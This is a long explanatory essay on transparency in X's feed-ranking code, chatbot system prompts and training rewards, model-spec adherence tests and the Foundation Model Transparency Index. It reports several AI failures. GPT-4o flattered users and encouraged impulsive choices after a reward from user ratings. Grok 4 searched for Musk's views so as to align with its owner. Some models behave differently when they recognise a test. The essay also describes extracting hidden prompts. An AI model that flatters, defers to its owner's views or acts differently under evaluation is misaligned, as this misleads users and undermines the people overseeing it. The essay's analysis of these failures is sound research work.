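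*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) describes a simulated feed that uses the weights Twitter published for replies, reposts and likes. The researchers had to train their own ranker on 18 features, compared with the thousands Twitter's used, and choose their own weight for quote posts because Twitter hadn't published one. Their simulation can compare scoring rules but can't reproduce the feed that real users saw.

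Readers also couldn't confirm that the published code was what ran. Messing saw no sign that it was inauthentic. But if someone's feed had looked different from what the code implied, the cause could have been different code, different settings or the unpublished network. Ruling out different code would take technical proof of which software the company's servers were running, which published source code doesn't provide. Checking the feed's behaviour from outside was also becoming harder, because Twitter had just raised the price of research-scale data access to about $500,000 a year.

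### Thirteen dead ends

In September 2025, X added more than 65,000 lines to the repository, bringing it to about 615,000, too many to read from start to finish. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back until they reached either code they could read or something X hadn't published. They found 13 such gaps in the published code. For instance, the code contained 30 action weights, all set to 0.0 by default. With those values, the formula would have given every post a base score of zero, so the real weights must have come from elsewhere.

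They also checked whether the live feed still used each piece of code. X had left much of the 2023 software in place, including files with 36 references to settings that no longer existed. Anyone searching the repository could have found traces of the subscriber boost and reported it as current, although its explicit multipliers no longer ran. A subscriber's verified status was still an input to the ranking network, but the release didn't show whether it raised or lowered a score.

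The update also added labels produced by Grok, a large language model. If this feature is switched on, Grok labels posts as spam, low quality or violent, among other things, and filters remove some of those posts. X published the filters but not the instructions given to Grok or the definitions of the labels. One label records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, this label is "used only for metrics tracking". Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that contradicted this, but they couldn't see what X's unpublished services did with the counts.

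### The Grok-based ranker and its weights

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a new repository. Its ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, adapted from an earlier Grok model. X's documentation says that the ranker predicts what a user will do from their history of likes, replies and shares, and that X removed "every single hand-engineered feature", such as an author's follower count. The software still multiplies each predicted probability by a weight for that action and adds the results.

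X published this formula in January without the action weights. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that the company withheld them "for security reasons". In May X (2026) added a small trained version of the ranker, which outsiders could run, and the code that places advertisements, but the documentation still gave no weight values. The weights finally appeared in August, in a release that Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* describes as 10 to 15 times larger than the previous code. These are some of the values copied from the repository by a marketing agency, Foreground Digital (2026), in *X published the real rules of reach*:

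| Predicted action | Action weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Visit to the author's profile | 0 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Asking to see less | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

With these weights, the question about bad advice scores 0.23 and the sunset 0.205, so the question still ranks higher, but narrowly. If the user and the question's author follow each other, the reply weight rises to 20 and the question scores much higher than the sunset.

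JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not counts of what other people have already done. Many users therefore erred when they divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in the code, rare actions get large weights partly because their tiny probabilities would otherwise hardly affect the score. Because the weights reflect both X's preferences and how often people take each action, they can't be read as a simple list of what X values.

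The August release disclosed more than any earlier one, but it is apparently still incomplete. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the live ranker's trained weights, Grok's instructions and the advertising auction among the parts X still withholds.

### Why a learned ranker tells readers less

Readers can tell what software does from a hand-written rule such as "multiply subscribers' scores by 4". A transformer's code describes the same multiplications whether the network raises subscribers' scores, lowers them or leaves them unchanged. Which of these it does depends on the weights it learned in training.

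X's treatment of subscribers became harder to inspect between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 anyone could read the multipliers for subscribers, but by 2025 verified status was one of many inputs to a network that X hadn't published. John Thickstun, a computer scientist quoted by Engadget, thinks that even X's own engineers are becoming less able to see how such decisions are made. The 2023 ranker also predicted probabilities, so another researcher was wrong to tell Engadget that the old system counted actual likes and shares while the new one predicts them. X made the system less readable by removing the hand-made inputs and most of the rules around the network.

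Outsiders might not need mechanistic interpretability to make up for the loss. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts twice, with verified status switched on and then off, much as the reporters in Rotterdam did with gender. The test requires running the actual ranker, which the published code alone doesn't make possible. The Grok labels are another difficulty, because a language model may label the same post differently on a second run. An auditor would need both the labels X stored at the time and the model that produced them.

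### Experiments on the feed

The formula contains no term for anger or for political party, so nobody could have inferred the feed's political effects from it. Researchers had to measure those effects on real users.

In a 2025 study in PNAS Nexus, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm put at the top of 806 users' feeds in February 2023 with the newest posts from the accounts each user followed. Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of those in the chronological set. Users said the political posts the algorithm chose made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer those posts to the chronological ones. This is direct evidence that ranking by predicted engagement can diverge from what people say they want.

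Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues tested, without X's cooperation, whether such posts change attitudes. In an experiment published in Science in November 2025, 1,256 people used a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for ten days during the 2024 American presidential campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them up for some participants and down for others. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and seeing more made them feel colder by a similar amount. The experiment shows that these posts affect attitudes, but it doesn't measure how many of them X's own ranking adds to people's feeds.

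Germain Gauthier and colleagues tested the whole algorithm in a 2023 experiment, published in Nature in 2026, that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Switching users from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased their engagement, made them 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and made them 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, apparently because people kept following the conservative activists they had found through it.

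Neither switch significantly changed how people felt about the opposing party, which seems to conflict with Piccardi's result. The most likely explanation is that Piccardi's extension targeted hostile posts directly, while switching feeds changes many things at once and may change the amount of hostile content much less.

None of the three experiments isolates the effect of the action weights. Outsiders can't learn whether a lower reply weight would have reduced angry content in the feed unless X runs that test and shares the results, or releases them if it already has. Milli's and Gauthier's figures describe the 2023 feed, before the Grok-based ranker, and only new experiments can show whether they still hold.

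### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some outsiders a right to more information than X chooses to publish. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and offer at least one feed that isn't based on profiling. They must also assess and reduce the risks that their design creates for things like elections and fundamental rights.

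Each large platform must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditors access to the data they need. Regulators can demand an explanation of how a recommender system works. Vetted researchers can apply through a national regulator for non-public data that they need to study systemic risks. The law doesn't mention source code here, but Bekavac and Mayer note that it doesn't rule out requests for it. They treat their 13 dead ends as a list of things to ask for, starting with the settings X actually uses. This may be the main use of a partial release, since a researcher who has read the code can ask for a particular value instead of "the algorithm".

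In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million after finding that its paid blue checkmark misled users into thinking X had verified an account, that its public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that it obstructed researchers' access to public data. The last finding matters most for inspection, because experiments and audits of the feed depend on that data. The fine did not concern the ranking system itself. Musk responded by calling for the EU to be abolished, and in February 2026 X asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine. Cases there usually take more than a year.

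The Commission has been investigating X's recommender system separately since December 2023, and in January 2026 it widened that investigation to cover the switch to Grok-based ranking. The same month, according to LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days*, the Commission extended an order requiring X to preserve material on its algorithms until the end of 2026. With those records, the Commission could compare the action weights X published in August with the ones X was using.

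## Grok's prompts and GPT-4o's rewards

A chatbot has nothing comparable to the readable numbers in X's ranking formula. Its behaviour comes partly from written instructions, which its owner can publish and can change in minutes, and partly from training, which leaves no list of what it rewarded. Two chatbots failed publicly in 2025, one mainly because of its instructions and the other mainly because of its training. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started posting about "white genocide" in May and praising Hitler in July, and xAI traced both failures to Grok's instructions. In April, an update to GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, made it flatter its users, and OpenAI blamed much of this on a change in the rewards used in training.

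### Instructions and rewards

A chatbot's system prompt, its standing instructions, can set a tone, describe tools, rule out topics or supply facts. Simon Willison, a programmer who collects such prompts, quotes one from August 2026 for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 that describes American export controls on two related models. The controls came after Opus 5's training data ended, so the data couldn't have covered them.

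If a company keeps its prompt private, outsiders can ask the chatbot for it. The chatbot may make one up, so they need a way to check its answer. Willison asked ChatGPT's study mode for its instructions in several ways and got the same text each time, which would be unlikely if the model were inventing it. GPT-5 was very resistant to sharing the hidden prompt that OpenAI apparently adds when outside software calls the model, but it could state the current date, which it must have got from hidden text.

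Nobody can extract a training reward by asking a chatbot for it, because the finished chatbot contains the weights that training produced but not the rules used to score its answers during training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company uses rewards. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of data and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. During reinforcement learning, the model then writes answers to prompts, OpenAI scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. OpenAI chooses how much each signal counts.

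### Grok in May 2025

People on X can ask Grok a question in a post, and it replies publicly. For a few hours on 14 May 2025, it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever the question. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes how this happened to a baseball podcast that had asked about Baltimore Orioles shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics.

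xAI said that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, without authorisation, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person or publish the wording. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, the person had got around xAI's review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

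xAI promised stricter reviews and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It also promised, as IT-Online reports, to publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. By November the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4, the reply bot and two other uses, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The survey found no published prompts for the leading models of DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba. In April 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI company that publishes the prompts of its chat products, a description that leaves out xAI.

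### The missing lines in July

Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent a serious failure within the next two months. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", in some cases without provocation. xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

Outsiders could read Grok's prompt, so they looked there for the cause. xAI had just added two instructions, which Fortune (2025) had already reported. One told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and the other told it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. Willison's best guess was that these instructions caused the problem.

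xAI gave a different explanation three days later, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code that feeds into Grok had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's staff ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system to see what changes, and blamed three lines. One told Grok "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply "just like a human" and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines made Grok repeat whatever opinions were already in a thread, including hate speech.

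Willison (2025) pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI updated the repository by hand, and the old instructions had reached the live bot by another path. Readers had therefore studied a genuine prompt but blamed different lines from the ones xAI blamed. They may have been partly right, because xAI apparently removed the "politically incorrect" line from Grok 3's prompt after the failure. To test either explanation, they would have needed all the text Grok was receiving on 8 July.

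Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could be the whole explanation, since a small change of wording doesn't make other companies' models talk like Nazis. If he is right, the old instructions explain why the failure began on 7 July but not why such a small change affected the model so much. That would depend on its training, which xAI didn't discuss in its statement.

Prompts with dates still let readers compare instructions with behaviour. The New York Times matched changes in the prompt with changes in Grok's political answers, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. On 8 July Grok said that the number of genders was potentially infinite. On 11 July, after being instructed not to trust mainstream media blindly, it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. This comparison assumes that the published prompt was the one in use, which the events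 of that week had given readers reason to doubt.

### Grok 4's searches for Musk's views

xAI released Grok 4 in the same week. Before answering, it displays some of its reasoning and the searches it runs. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and Palestine and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views.

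Willison repeated the test in a post of 11 July, asking Grok for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. Grok searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and answered "Israel". In another user's test, it looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments.

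In *Grok*, Willison (2025) also got the chatbot to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool. Neither mentioned Musk, and the prompt told Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversy. Willison guessed that the prompt's opening words, which say that xAI built Grok, led the model to treat its owner's opinion as relevant. On 15 July, xAI confirmed that when people asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for statements by xAI or Musk in order to align itself with the company.

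The searches are better evidence than the reasoning printed around them, because a model's account of why it did something may be wrong, but the system did send the query and receive Musk's posts. Anyone who had read only the prompt would have expected balanced research. The habit of searching for Musk's posts came from the model's training, or from its training combined with a harmless sentence in the prompt, and xAI didn't say which part of training was responsible. As a fix, xAI added another instruction that Grok's answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

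### GPT-4o's flattering update

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It didn't publish the size of the new reward or the result of training without it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

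Before release, OpenAI ran its standard tests of ability and behaviour, which did not yet include one for sycophancy, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who try each model by hand said that the new version's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and released it.

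The A/B test was poorly suited to catch this fault. It measured, among other things, the share of thumbs-up ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who had extracted the prompt before and after this change could easily have concluded that the prompt had caused the flattery.

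Users noticed the behaviour themselves but learned about the reward only from OpenAI. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its longer account of 2 May identified the new reward signal and described the testers' doubts, neither of which outsiders could check independently.

### How a small reward reverses a ranking

Suppose a user writes, "I've quit my job to sell my own hot sauce. I have savings for two months. Good idea?" The model produces two answers. One suggests selling at weekend markets first and asking for the job back. The other praises the user's courage and says that the money will follow. The main reward, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, slightly favours the candid answer. Users much prefer the flattering one. The total score is

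total = main reward + w × expected user rating

where w is the weight that the developer gives to ratings. The numbers here are invented:

| Answer | Main reward | Expected user rating | Total if w = 0.2 | Total if w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Flattering | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The candid answer leads by 0.10 on the main reward and trails by 0.40 on ratings, so the flattering answer has the higher total once w exceeds 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. At w = 0.3, the ratings still contribute much less to either total than the main reward does, but they determine which answer scores higher. Training then makes flattery more likely, and this happens across a great many prompts.

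An outsider can't infer w from the flattering answer, because training would have favoured that answer equally if the main reward had scored it at 0.82 without any user ratings. X's action weights also decide which of two closely scored posts ranks higher, but the feed still uses those numbers every time it runs. Reading GPT-4o's internals wouldn't have recovered w either. Interpretability researchers might find a feature for flattery and show that it affects the answers, but they would need OpenAI's training records to learn that thumbs-up ratings had strengthened it.

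OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when its models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures, especially to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI compared training answers with and without these words and found that one reward signal scored the creature answers higher. The mentions then spread beyond the Nerdy setting. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so the prompt for OpenAI's coding tool included an instruction never to talk about goblins, raccoons or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant. Anyone who read that instruction could guess that the model had a goblin problem, but only OpenAI could trace it to a reward.

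### Published statements of intended behaviour

Some companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Model Spec as a formal framework for how models follow instructions, resolve conflicts, respect users' freedom and stay safe. OpenAI keeps revising it. According to the company's *Model Release Notes*, on 18 August 2026 it clarified how models should respond to false premises and relate to teenagers, and added a section on models being clear about their own limits.

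Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe it as a statement of Anthropic's intentions that plays a crucial role in training and "directly shapes Claude's behavior". Some outside evidence supports the claim about training. Late in 2025, before Anthropic released the document, Richard Weiss used only black-box access to get Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long text about its values that wasn't in its system prompt. Willison (2026) recounts in *Claude's new constitution* that Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed the company had used the text in training. Weiss's discovery shows that the model had absorbed the text, but not that the model acts on it.

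### How well models follow the documents

To measure adherence, researchers usually split a document into rules, write prompts that test each one, and have a language model judge the answers. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed as a minimum standard that a company's model should follow the company's own document when another copy of the model is the judge. Anthropic's model did so 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent. The Google figure is the least reliable because it is based on rules written in 2022 for an earlier system called Sparrow, and it is unclear whether they still apply.

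Judges can also apply rules too literally. Under one OpenAI rule, models should try to prevent imminent harm but offer only generic advice, with a disclaimer. The judges failed models for explaining how to perform CPR, even though CPR would have prevented the harm. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a manager about to address the board asks for a paragraph promising that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by half, with no caveats. Where OpenAI's five models disagreed most about how to respond, all five broke the Model Spec in 9.7 percent of cases, compared with 0.7 percent where they disagreed least. Some of these cases involved contradictions within the Model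 Spec, so no answer could satisfy it. The three judges agreed only moderately about what counted as a breach, partly because they interpreted the rules differently.

Three studies from 2026 tested GPT-4o and a newer OpenAI model against the Model Spec. Their failure rates are far apart:

| Study | Kind of test | GPT-4o | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and Wolfe | 596 mostly everyday prompts | 28% | 13% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) |
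| *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* | Long conversations designed to provoke a breach | 11.7% | 3.6% (GPT-5.2) |
| Rhodes and Singer | The strictest rules only, with plain and adversarial prompts | 41.5% | 31.7% (GPT-5.5) |

In the first study, OpenAI's own *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had GPT-5 Thinking grade each answer from 1 to 7 and counted only a 6 or 7 as compliant. In one test, the instructions allow the chatbot to reply only with a single haiku, and the user asks for three. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts aren't weighted by importance or by how often such situations arise.

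*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* used an automated auditing agent to put models under pressure over several turns. It also tested Claude models against Anthropic's constitution and found violations fell from 15 percent for Sonnet 4 to 2 percent for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers couldn't tell from outside whether training on such documents had caused the improvement. It could also be explained by better training in general or by evaluation awareness, a model's tendency to behave differently when it recognises a test.

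Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, got the highest failure rates, and some features of their method push the figures up. Their software tended to drop qualifications when it extracted rules from the documents, so some models failed rules that were stricter than the originals. Rhodes and Singer also left out rules that they could test only by asking for prohibited content, and models usually obey those rules. GPT-4o failed 35 percent of the time on the strictest rules, and changing the judge moved that rate to between 22.5 and 42.5 percent but barely changed the ranking of the models.

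The newer model did better in all three studies, which is good evidence of progress. But the failure rates depend too heavily on the choice of rules, prompts and judge for any one of them to be treated as ChatGPT's overall rate of rule-breaking. Rhodes and Singer also found that two Claude models broke the Model Spec's strictest rules at rates of 22 and 23 percent, lower than GPT-5.5's rate. Anthropic had no part in writing those rules, so a high score doesn't show that a company trained its model on the document.

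*Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) notes that outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used to train a given model, which also weakens comparisons across versions. Rhodes and Singer tested a version of GPT-4o that was sixteen months older than the rules they applied to it.

### The value of a published goal

The best argument for publishing these documents is that outsiders can then identify breaches. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, so critics could say that GPT-4o had broken OpenAI's own rules, and OpenAI agreed. When Grok failed in May, xAI said that the change had violated its "internal policies and core values", but it hadn't published a comparable document, so nobody outside the company could check this. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* adds that parents, for example,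 could use such a document to decide whether a chatbot suits their children, and that users could report answers that depart from it.

Chan also wants companies to report how often their models break each rule and what they do to prevent it. He points out that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorised changes to the system prompt, though such a change had caused the failure in May. He concedes that pressure to report good results could lead companies to write vaguer rules or drop the difficult ones. A company is also unlikely to publish a goal that people would object to, such as secret loyalty to its owner.

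The main objection is that stating a goal isn't evidence that the model learned it. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy was public throughout the GPT-4o episode, and the model's training rewarded following the Model Spec, among other things. But readers couldn't see how much weight that reward had relative to users' thumbs-up ratings. OpenAI itself concluded that "stating our goals isn't enough" without strong tests.

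Even a model that passes the tests may have learned something else. In research on models that pursue reward for its own sake, OpenAI gives the example of teaching a model that its grader prefers one style of code. If the model adopts that style, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that the user wants the same thing. The researchers therefore make the grader's preferences conflict with those of the user or the developer and observe which the model follows. The test requires training the model to believe particular things about its grader, which the public can't do with ChatGPT. Later audits have looked for concealed objectives more directly.

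## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

xAI chose to publish Grok's prompts and OpenAI chose to publish its Model Spec, but scattered releases like these don't show which company tells the public more. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT try to measure this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each developer from 0 to 100 on what it discloses about its flagship foundation model, meaning a large general-purpose model on which other products depend. The latest of the three editions came out in December 2025, and the 13 companies in it averaged about 40.

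### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

Much of the evidence comes from documents that developers write about their own work. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, modelled on the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. In a datasheet, a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned the data, what uses it is suited to and who maintains it.

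Margaret Mitchell led the team that proposed model cards in 2019. A model card lists a model's version, intended uses, training and test data, known limits, and accuracy for different groups of people. *MÖVE* (2026), which presents a set of language model tests for the German public sector, argues that without adequate documentation, the institution that adopts a model has to assess its risks in place of the company that supplies it.

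Meta and OpenAI published system cards in 2022. A system card covers the model and its filters and other safeguards. It usually reports the developer's safety tests, the work of any outside testers and the risks that remain. Developers don't follow a common template. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 was about 120 pages long.

Even companies that publish such documents often leave out basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) gave six companies, including Google and OpenAI, no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

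### How a company earns points

The researchers use 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point:

- 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, including data, human labour, computing power, energy and money.
- 30 model indicators cover its design, abilities, risks and safeguards, and how the company released it.
- 36 downstream indicators cover who uses the model and for what, what the company forbids, and how it handles misuse and security incidents.

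In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked 19 developers to report on every indicator, and 14 did. In 2025 they asked 23, and seven did. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used websites, model cards, papers and regulatory filings to write reports for six more companies they considered too important to leave out. An AI agent searched the same material. For each company, it missed information the researchers had found on 4 to 16 indicators and found information they had missed on 8 to 17.

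Two members of the team score every indicator separately. In 2025 they agreed 89 percent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then sees its scores and can object or disclose more. In 2023, according to *How Transparent Are Foundation Model Developers?*, eight of the ten companies contested theirs. In 2025 this stage raised the average score by almost ten points.

A company earns a point by explicitly disclosing what the indicator specifies, or by saying that it lacks the information and naming who has it. For example, it could name the cloud provider that knows how much electricity the training used.

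One upstream indicator covers licensed data, which a developer pays a publisher or website to use. To earn the point, the developer must name its five largest sources by volume. The press has reported many such deals, but only IBM earned it. AI21 Labs earned 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data, missing only this one.

One downstream indicator gives a company a point for clearly explaining what happens to its training data when a user asks it to delete a conversation. The company may remove the conversation from the user's account but keep a copy in the data for its next model. OpenAI earned the point for describing its policy. Anthropic didn't, because it left unclear how a deletion request affects the training data for current and future models. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also don't say in their privacy policies whether or how they remove such data. The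 researchers don't test whether companies actually delete the data.

### Scores from 2023 to 2025

| Company | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
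| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| Average of all companies scored that year | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, mostly because the set of companies changed. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of 55 to 49. The five that dropped out had averaged about 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers averaged about 22.

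Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers changed most of the test. Of the 100 indicators, 9 are unchanged, 36 are adapted from old ones, and 55 are new. Some are deliberately stricter. For example, a developer could once earn a point by describing its model's abilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of training.

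Scores also depend on who writes the reports. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that facts companies made public for that edition added 14 points on average. In 2025, Anthropic and Mistral no longer wrote their own reports. The seven companies that did averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. That gap partly reflects how open the companies are and partly how much work they put into the exercise.

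Cases where a company stopped disclosing something are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average scores. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its supplier of computing power. Neither company gave the equivalent information in 2025. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4, which explains part of the fall in its score from 60 to 31. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Google was so late with the model card for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers raised the issue. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18 partly because its 2024 entry was a model that anyone could download and its 2025 entry was closed.

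### What companies withhold, and why

Companies disclosed least about the make-up of their training data, earning 15 percent of the available points on average. They averaged 25 percent for data on how people use the model, 26 percent for computing power and 29 percent for information about who uses the model and in which products. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about environmental impact. No company adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise the model, so readers can't tell how many of the test answers were in the training data.

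About half of the companies described their stages of training and what each was for, fewer than in earlier editions. Even meeting this indicator would reveal little about incentives, because it requires a clear description of each stage's learning objective or of how the stage changes the model, but not the weight of each reward. OpenAI could therefore have met it without disclosing how much users' ratings counted in training GPT-4o.

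Competition is the reason companies give most plainly for withholding information. Anthropic's report describes the missing information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that disclosing the amount of computing power together with the number of parameters (another word for weights), the architecture and a summary of the training data would help rivals work out its methods and might also help attackers. On training data, it cites the risk of poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material where a developer will collect it.

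Wan and colleagues put more emphasis on copyright suits when explaining why developers don't disclose their training data. A developer that lists its sources may give evidence to people who want to sue it, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright suit. The German developer Aleph Alpha said in 2024 that it had no training data to show outsiders because German copyright law required it to delete the data after use.

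These reasons can't explain all of the secrecy. Eight companies, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect their weights from theft, even though they could easily have cited security as a reason not to. IBM earned all 34 upstream points, but it also has less to protect, since it put the total cost of one of its Granite models at just $10 million. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most.

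Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that companies could publish the computing power behind each model right away, because they already know the figure. OpenAI's Sam Altman had recently said the company wanted to be "extremely transparent". Google's objection depends on outsiders combining several facts, so it is weaker against Ritchie's request for a single fact than against the Index.

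### Disclosure, truth and safety

Nathan Lambert and three colleagues made the main criticism of the Index in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023), written for EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. They argued that the Index measures how well a company documents a commercial product. GPT-4 scored 48 in the first edition and got half the points for methods and basic facts, although in their view OpenAI had revealed nothing substantial about how it made the model. They also objected to awarding points for writing about possible harms, which they compared to a gun seller handing out pamphlets on firearm injuries, something that may be useful but doesn't make the seller more transparent.

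The critics also worried that companies could game the Index. A company could score 82 by copying what at least one rival already did, and a large company could hire people to write the documents. The critics declared an interest in the outcome, since they or their institutions had helped make BLOOM-Z, an openly released research model. The Index had marked it down for lacking things like a policy on banning users, but by the critics' count it deserved 85.

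*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had already conceded much of this. It warned that readers would mistake a high score for responsibility, that companies could use openness to fend off regulation, and that they might game the scores. It advised using the Index alongside other measures of company behavior. It also admitted, in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote, that the researchers had usually rounded half-points up. For the 2025 edition, the researchers set stricter standards and had outsiders, including Lambert, review the new indicators.

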